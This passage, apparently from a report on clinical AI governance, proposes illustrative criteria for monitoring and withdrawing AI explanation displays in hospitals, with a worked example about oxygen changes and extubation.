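*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of clinical AI in use, found limited direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models, so hospitals have little experience to draw on. The developer and hospital should therefore agree on criteria before launch and name the person who can act on them. The thresholds below are illustrative.

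| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| After an update, the explanation fails its fidelity check | Switch it off that day and restore it only after it passes |
| An input warning misses a value known to be wrong | Suspend the advice that depends on that input as well |
| More than one in ten users draw a dangerous conclusion from the display | Withdraw it, redesign it and repeat the comprehension test |
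| Staff dismiss most warnings before they could have read them | Reduce unnecessary warnings and test the new threshold silently |
| A repeat simulation shows a net increase in harm | Remove the explanation for that kind of decision |
| Staff rarely open it, and tests show no benefit | Take it off the screen but keep it in the log for investigators |

An explanation that meets one of these criteria should be removed even if it is popular. Removing it changes the system, so the developer has to check that staff can still interpret the advice and that the safety case does not rely on the explanation as a safeguard.

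The decision may differ from one use to another. The results in the 200-recommendation example might hold for both small oxygen changes and extubation. If a hospital then judged a wrong acceptance to be twice as harmful as a wrong refusal for oxygen changes, but ten times as harmful for extubation, it would keep the explanation for oxygen changes and remove it for extubation until a new version passed the simulation.
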